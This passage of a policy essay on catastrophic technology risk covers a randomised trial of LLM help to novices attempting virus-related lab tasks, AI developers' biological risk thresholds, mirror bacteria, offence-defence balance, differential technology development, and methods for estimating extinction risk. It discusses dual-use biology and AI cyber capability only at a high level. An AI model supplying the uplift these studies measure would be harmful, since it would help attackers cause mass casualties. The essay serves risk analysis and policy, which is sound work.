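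*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people recruited in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Working alone, they attempted five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed.

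Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
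| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The gap between the groups in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who kept attending. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They got further than the other group at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, but most of them got stuck before the end.

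Part of the explanation is that the AI systems often recommended the wrong materials for the most technical task, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI heavily did no better than those who used it little. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

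The result does not show that AI is useless to novices. Before the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

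The trial also differed from a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and a real group would have more than eight weeks. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to have appeared.

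Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the chance of a successful attack by the same factor as the chance of success at one laboratory task. In the simple model, with a million people and the original figures, a factor of 1.4 would raise the ten-year risk from 63 per cent to about 75 per cent, and a factor of 2.6 would raise it to 93 per cent. With ten thousand people, the risk would rise from 1 per cent to 1.4 or 2.6 per cent. If AI instead persuaded ten times as many people that such a project was within their reach, the risk in the smaller group would rise to almost 10 per cent. The trial could not measure this persuasive effect, because the researchers chose the participants and gave them the laboratory. Its results are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to recognise and correct an AI system's mistakes.

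### The thresholds that AI developers use

AI companies assess their own systems for dual-use risks before releasing them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how these assessments work. A company identifies ways its systems could contribute to a catastrophe and defines the capabilities that would make this possible. It tests each new model for those capabilities and commits to particular safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. Beyond the highest thresholds, sometimes called red lines, the company is supposed to stop until it has found a way to proceed safely.

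The thresholds usually combine a type of harm with a type of person. Under the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025, a model reached the main biological threshold if it could substantially help someone with only basic training produce a known kind of weapon. OpenAI's higher threshold included helping an expert create a new one. In Tucker's terms, the companies were assessing how much a model makes weapons more accessible and easier to misuse. Like Tucker, they assumed that someone would want to misuse them.

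In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the novice threshold. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies called these decisions precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that a novice could succeed. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had access to Opus 4 series models without the safety classifiers, and gained little that the researchers could measure. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because a company that waits for proof of danger will release the dangerous model before it has that proof. The trial's range of plausible effects also includes increases that many people would find alarming.

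*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* helps explain why testing a model can be only part of an assessment. In its analysis of biological risk, the hazard is the model's capability, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Tests of the model cover only the hazard. An AI company mostly cannot observe the factors that determine how many people would use the model to carry out a release and how many of those attempts would succeed.

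Outside reviewers have found the companies' policies weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

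Several of the weaknesses affect dual-use assessment. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers beyond a fixed list that includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some companies judge their risk relative to what competitors have already released. If everyone does this, each release lowers the standard for the next, and *N* grows even though no company believes its own release made a difference.

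Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not behaviour, so a company could be more or less careful than its score suggests. They also had to use judgement in scoring, as Tucker's contributors did. Written commitments matter more than they used to, however, because the European Union's code of practice for the largest AI models requires companies to supply such policies. A California law also allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own policy, though a vague policy is harder to violate.

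### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a useful test of these methods because nobody has made one. Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium.

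In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

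Concern about the usability of mirror life is currently low. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports estimates that mirror life is at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect it could become possible within a few decades. Chemists can already make many individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines, and some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell.

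A technology's usability as a weapon is harder to rate. A mirror bacterium might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and doctors would have few treatments for it. But a weapon that spreads through the whole environment would eventually reach whoever released it, so it would suit only someone who wanted to kill everybody or who wrongly believed they could control it. Kalra and colleagues think that mistaken belief is a realistic motive.

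Creating the bacteria is very difficult, which rules out a group like Aum for the foreseeable future. The first success might take a leading laboratory many years. After that, this protection could disappear quickly, because living bacteria copy themselves and a thief would need only a sample.

The greatest concern about mirror life is that its harms would be hard to mitigate. The WHO expects that most existing antibiotics would not work and that no vaccine would be ready. Researchers might, with great difficulty, develop treatments for people, but protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help show that an organism had escaped but would not by itself stop the spread.

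These ratings point in different directions, and the National Academies' framework has no formula for combining them. The committee also assessed only deliberate attacks, not safety. Yet an accident is the most plausible route to disaster, because the scientists who might build a mirror bacterium would mostly do so out of curiosity or to manufacture medicines. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it could be devastating if the bacteria "unintentionally got out of control". This is close to what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, in which responsible people cause an accident.

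| Factor | Deliberate misuse | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Nobody can do it yet | Nobody can do it yet |
| Usability as a weapon | Poor for anyone who wants to survive | Irrelevant; what matters is whether the organism could survive outside the laboratory |
| Requirements of actors | Very high at first, much lower once a sample exists | Only leading laboratories, which are also the likeliest to try |
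| Potential for mitigation | Very limited after release | Very limited after release |

When the simple model is applied to attacks, *s* is the tiny share of people who want a catastrophe, but an accident can happen without anyone wanting one. Suppose ten laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting them escape. The expected number of escapes would be 0.1 a year, which gives the same 63 per cent risk over a decade as a million people with access to a weapon. Background checks would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of an accidental escape.

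It is uncertain whether an escaped mirror bacterium would cause a catastrophe. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, which would put it at a disadvantage in nature. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British scientific advisers have also suggested that the reversed shapes that help it evade the immune system could make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism, and safe studies of its parts would leave doubts about how the whole organism would behave.

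Most of the response to mirror life so far has been voluntary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for attempts to create it, whereas Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders, followed, after more discussion, by regulation of the key enabling technologies.

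That discussion will be difficult because someone has to decide where useful chemistry ends and building a living cell begins. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Ireland (2026) finds in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the broad agreement against it might suggest.

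In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, argued that governments cannot wait and adapt to mirror life, because there may be few warning signs before someone first creates it and no way to undo it afterwards. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work openly with China. They think secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that it could start a competition to develop mirror life. Their proposal applies Sears's idea of mutual restraint before a weapon exists, when no country has an advantage to give up.

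There are some signs of official interest. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued its own warning about mirror organisms in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss them. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that American government documents now mention mirror organisms and that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban when they met that month, but it does not report an agreement. A ban on creating the first mirror bacterium would prevent both accidents and attacks. Once a laboratory had one, governments would need containment to prevent accidents and security to prevent attacks, and both would have to work every time.

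## Whether defences can keep pace, and whether the order of invention can be steered

A technology that a million people could misuse is much less dangerous if a cheap defence stops nearly all of them. How likely such a defence is depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing or limiting that harm. International relations scholars developed the idea to study wars of conquest. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one.

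Critics complain that scholars can neither agree on a definition of the balance between attack and defence nor measure it. This is partly because the balance depends on who is attacking whom, by what means and for what purpose, so nobody can give a single figure for "biotechnology" or "AI". The balance can also change as a technology spreads, because more people and machines work on both attacks and defences.

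### Why the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between attack and defence often changes when both sides double their spending, whereas a fixed ratio of three to one implies that it stays the same. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an attacker can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to pass. Partly because of the cost, France had not extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, and in 1940 Germany went round it. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might have done better.

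Their software example concerns "zero days", which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, the defender finds and repairs *D*, and the two search independently. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

that still work. The table applies this to an illustrative program with 100 flaws, when both sides make the same effort.

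| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left to exploit. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the attacker can break through weak points in the line until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

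They identify four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point must defeat an attack there, and the defender must have enough resources to fully protect every point. Partial protection must leave gaps worth exploiting. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about full protection, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they could block every path to the target. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fires two at each missile, a quarter of the missiles will get through. If the attack then grows from four missiles to 400 and the defence grows in proportion, the number getting through rises from one to 100, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe are a little more hopeful about defence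 against swarms of drones, since defending drones could hover in place and take on several attackers in turn.

The software pattern doesn't hold if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders can find the old ones. The average can also be misleading when one successful attack is enough. Even if both sides in the example find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker will have found, on average, about one that the defender missed, which might be enough to shut down a power grid.

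These are idealised models, and the evidence on real software is limited. The best study that Garfinkel and Dafoe could cite suggested that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws, which is what the model predicts when both sides make little effort. Automated tools might change this, because attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

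### Publishing dangerous knowledge

Research can help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it, and the mousepox result is an example. But keeping a danger secret also hides it from people who could prepare for it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that determine whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

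Publication makes the most difference to attackers in what Toby Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. For example, if 100 groups wanted to misuse a discovery, but 50 could not apply it and 20 would have made the discovery anyway, publication would help the other 30. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a rival laboratory will soon publish the same result, because every laboratory could say the same. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

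Disclosing a problem helps defenders if they did not already know about it, if it has a solution, and if people can implement that solution at a reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet all three conditions. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

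Research on making a virus more dangerous has few of these advantages. Some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine, and health services have to deliver existing vaccines person by person. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbours build better shelters.

People who move between fields can misjudge whether to publish a weakness. In 2003 a computer security researcher followed the customs of his field, where flaws are easy to fix, and published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

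Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers were making the same mistake. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not a complete argument for secrecy.

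In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they warned the suppliers privately and helped to update the software. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work. This approach, customary in computer security, suited the case because the weakness was in software, which can be repaired in a way that the human immune system cannot.

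### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and cyberattacks

The same considerations give different answers for three of the dangers that worry governments most.

| | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack | Nine states | States, and perhaps small groups | States, criminals and individuals |
| What holds attackers back | Scarce materials, fear of retaliation | Lack of skill, danger to themselves | Repairs, and the limited damage most attacks can do |
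| Main defence once an attack begins | None that works against a large attack | Detection, clean air, masks, vaccines | Repairing flaws, isolating machines, restoring data |
| Time needed to protect most people | Not achievable at present | Months or years | Hours to years |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that favours the attacker. The American Physical Society concluded in 2025 that it remains very difficult to build a reliable defence against even a few fairly simple intercontinental missiles. Protection comes instead from deterrence and the scarcity of bomb material. A technology that strongly favours attack can therefore be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that favours it weakly but is available to far more people.

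Publishing information helped defenders during the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December, which was remarkably fast by historical standards. But most people had to wait much longer to get one, and for many the vaccines came too late. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

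Other defences do not require anyone to identify the virus first. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner indoor air halves that number, and masks and testing cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person infects an average of 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6). The outbreak then shrinks, although neither reduction would have been enough alone. A deliberate attacker could make these measures less effective by releasing several pathogens in many places or choosing one that does not spread through the air.

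Cyber defence is changing fastest. In 2026, leading AI systems carried out long simulated attacks in evaluations with little human help, and at least one developer limited access to its AI systems' strongest cyber abilities. AI can also find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

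A software patch protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable well over 100,000 computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals. Finding flaws faster could make this problem worse, because attackers can learn from each published patch where the flaw was. Defenders have the best prospects where updates are automatic, and the worst in old industrial equipment that operators cannot easily switch off.

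### Differential technological development

If defences often fail because they arrive too late, it may help to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed doing this in 2002 through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even if people will eventually build every possible technology, it is better for them to develop a vaccine before the virus it protects against.

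Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed this into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*. They recommend considering how technologies affect one another instead of judging each separately, and speeding up the development of three kinds that reduce risk. Sandberg gives examples of each in *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology, such as a code lock on a nuclear weapon, changes the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, leaves the danger as it is but reduces the harm. A substitute, such as solar panels in place of coal, does the same job with less risk.

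Solar power is the best evidence that deliberate effort can change when a technology arrives. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by 89 per cent. Governments and companies that paid for panels when they were expensive therefore made cheap ones available sooner. But solar power had large commercial markets, which a vaccine against a hypothetical virus lacks.

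Anders Sandberg has more confidence in speeding up protective technologies than in banning dangerous ones. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. In 1995, for example, states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to copy and in demand. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could send the code over the internet.

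The number of actors who can make a decision is another reason to favour speeding up protection. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. This is called the "unilateralist's curse". The same effect helps protective projects. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing a project's value, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. Both calculations are illustrative and assume that the decisions are independent.

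Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adds a political condition in *d/acc* (2025). He calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing tools that make defence easier without concentrating power. He rejects arrangements like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon because a central authority can be the source of the danger. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months without police surveillance, because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus and hospitals can make vaccines from public instructions.

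However, a shift towards defence may not help at every stage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large armies and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is more likely but quicker and cheaper. This part of the result would not apply to weapons that could kill billions of people, so the model is a better guide to conventional war.

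### Prediction, dual use and competition

People who want to steer technology face the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are unclear, and by the time they become clear, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Rules can also go out of date quickly. A 2024 Californian bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Buterin points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced a leading model for a reported $6 million.

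Some dangers do come with enough warning to prepare a defence. A large enough quantum computer could break most of today's encryption. Nobody has built one yet, but cryptographers have already developed replacements because they know exactly what attacks the new encryption must withstand. The original version of *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, 2022) also finds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are much easier to see.

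Protective tools can be dual-use. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI system built to write fake news so that its makers could learn to detect it. When the makers filtered Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that remained were harder to catch, and an attacker with the detector could do the same. Researchers have also proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, but Sandberg notes that these carry their own biological risks. It is hard to hurt anyone with simple protections such as air filters or stocks of masks, so a funder worried about misuse can begin there.

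The hardest objection is that competitors may not slow down. Buterin accepts that slowing technology is unstable, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. Critics concerned about AI told him that speeding up good technologies would not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. He replied that the law should first make people liable for the harm their AI systems cause. He would extend this liability to the owners of any equipment an AI system took over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

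If that proved too weak, *d/acc* proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week, and no one could approve some machines without approving all of them. The scheme would give a few institutions great power, which fits awkwardly with his preference for decentralisation. Governments would also have to accept it for their armed forces, which safety laws usually exempt and which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

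Developing a defence sooner can reduce risk without a rival's consent. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 10 years and its defence in 15, and that each year between them carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the gap is about 23 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by three years reduces it to about 10 per cent, even if nobody delays the weapon. These figures are illustrative. If no defence is possible, only restraint or control of access would help.

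### The urn, the map and the record of foresight

Choosing which technologies to speed up requires some idea of what is coming. In Bostrom's urn, we can't predict what we will draw unless the balls carry clues to their colour. His modified version adds these clues and connects some of the balls with elastic bands, so that pulling out one brings others with it. For example, a cheaper machine for making DNA could bring dangerous uses as well as useful ones.

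Ćirković prefers mapping possible technologies to relying on surveillance and policing, partly because surveillance and policing begin only after somebody has made the discovery. To draw the map, he would use "exploratory engineering", which works out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Aerospace planners already use mathematical methods to rank possible technologies by several uncertain and conflicting criteria, and he would like to extend these methods to all technology.

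That is a very large extension, because aerospace planners compare a short list of options in a field they know well. Ćirković also concedes that the greatest threats may work through society rather than through a single destructive device. He mentions that advances in neurotechnology could distort public debate around the world, an effect that knowledge of the physics would not be enough to predict.

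Past forecasts give some support to both men. People who understand a technology can correctly predict what it needs and still misjudge what it will eventually do. In 1714 the Swedish thinker Emanuel Swedenborg saw that a flying machine would need an engine powerful for its weight, almost two centuries before anyone had one. But Orville Wright, who made the first powered flight, later said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris.

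They can be even worse at judging whether it will do good or harm. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors, whose job was to spot information hazards, saw no value in this and let him publish it. American engineers later used his book to develop stealth aircraft.

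Sandberg thinks such judgements are more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to learn from experience. Nuclear weapons met the first condition because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and mirror bacteria meet it too. But these are selected examples. Nobody has counted how many confident warnings came to nothing or how many dangers arrived without one, so we cannot tell from the record how much of Ćirković's map people could draw.

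Even a correct warning may not lead to restraint. After thinking of the nuclear chain reaction, Szilard tried to keep the physics secret. But in 1939 he helped persuade Roosevelt to begin the research that led to the atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first.

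## Whether the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe can be estimated

Even when a warning is correct, an assessor must decide how much to spend on the danger and what to give up to avoid it. That decision depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which nobody can calculate from past frequency because no existential catastrophe has happened. People still publish estimates, and those for the same danger often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

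### Where the numbers come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods of producing them. About 45 per cent of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data or a model. The table covers the main methods and gives the reviewers' informal ratings of their rigour.

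| Method | What it needs | Problem with a new technology | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies and simple models | A record of similar or smaller events | There may be no record, or conditions may have changed | Low |
| Fault trees | A list of the ways a system could fail, with probabilities | Nobody can list every route to failure | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | The same, plus how each failure affects the others | Needs many more probabilities, most of them guesses | High to medium |
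| Adapted scientific models | A good model of ordinary cases | Usually there is no such model | High |
| Opinion surveys | Informed and independent people | Experts share biases and have had no feedback | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Experts, several rounds and a skilled organiser | The same, though experts have to give reasons | High to medium |
| Prediction markets | Traders who expect to be paid | Nobody can collect a winning bet on extinction | Medium |

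Past frequencies are most useful for estimating the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which leave craters and ash. Even then, a short record can be misleading. An event with a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 67 per cent chance of not happening in a century. Near misses can provide further evidence. When there are records of smaller events, researchers can assume a mathematical relationship between size and frequency and extend it to larger ones. They have used this method to estimate deaths from biological attacks, but the results depend heavily on whether the relationship holds for events far larger than any in the data.

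Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. For example, a pandemic caused by influenza research would require a laboratory infection and then a failure to contain it. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate this risk, but Beard and colleagues found that their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model was clear, but it did not include a method for choosing the probabilities to put into it.

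To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, marking whether each failure requires all of several causes or any one of them. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that a power cut disables both, the probability that both fail rises to about one in 900. Bayesian networks can represent such shared causes, but only those the analyst has identified.

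Expert estimates depend a lot on how the question is asked. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, they tended to reject the idea altogether. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them describe what such a disease would need to be like. They then gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well. Only one expert still thought it impossible, arguing that public health services would always respond well enough, which is a claim others can examine.

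### What human survival can establish

Some of these difficulties do not apply to natural hazards, because the length of time humanity has survived is evidence about their combined risk, including the risk from hazards nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculate how likely that survival would have been at different constant extinction rates. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, which is weaker evidence against that rate. If the count starts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance falls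 to one in 870,000 a year.

Humanity's survival might have been luck, however, because only a species that has survived can study its own history. Its record would contain no extinction even if extinction were common. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this observer bias could matter. If the extinction rate were one in 1,000 a year, a few species might still survive long enough to develop science. Most of those would have developed it unusually early and would look back on about a thousand years of history, far less than humanity's 200,000. In their simplest model, the bias at most doubles the upper limits on the extinction rate.

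The bias could be much worse if intelligent observers always needed almost exactly 200,000 years to appear, because every observer would then see a long history however high the risk of extinction was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. Their limits on the extinction rate are also consistent with evidence less vulnerable to the bias, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the 1.7 million years for which *Homo erectus* survived.

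The same method puts only a weak limit on the risk from new technologies. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. At the weaker standard of one in ten, that excludes only extinction rates above about 2.8 per cent a year, a rate that would give a 94 per cent chance of extinction within a century. This calculation is illustrative, but under any given standard, an 81-year record limits the risk far less than a 200,000-year one. The method is even less useful for a technology invented last year, which has almost no record, or for future inventions, which have none.

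Natural hazards may also have become more dangerous. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that Seth Baum cautions that the limit of one in 870,000 leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern societies. Unlike early humans, modern societies depend on power grids and could mistake an asteroid for a nuclear attack.

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction without evidence about particular hazards. In one version of the "doomsday argument", the present is a random moment in human history, so there is a 2.5 per cent chance that it falls in the last fortieth. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction within about 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance within a century. The argument can provide a starting estimate to update with evidence,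 but it does not itself include new hazards such as the invention of the hydrogen bomb.

### When the calculation might be wrong

Physics sometimes allows a direct calculation when a catastrophe has no precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. In a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. They also wrote that their argument was complicated, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

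How much safety does such a calculation provide? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that it gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their illustration, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

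The ignition argument could have failed at any of the three levels that Toby Ord and colleagues distinguish. The theory of nuclear reactions might have been inadequate, the model might have left out an important reaction, or somebody might have made an arithmetic error. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test far exceeded its predicted yield because experts who knew that the stakes were high had left an important reaction out of their model.

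Errors in science are common enough to matter when estimating very small risks. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 deserved retraction, after allowing for the lighter scrutiny that most journals receive. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. A safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of destroying the planet below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

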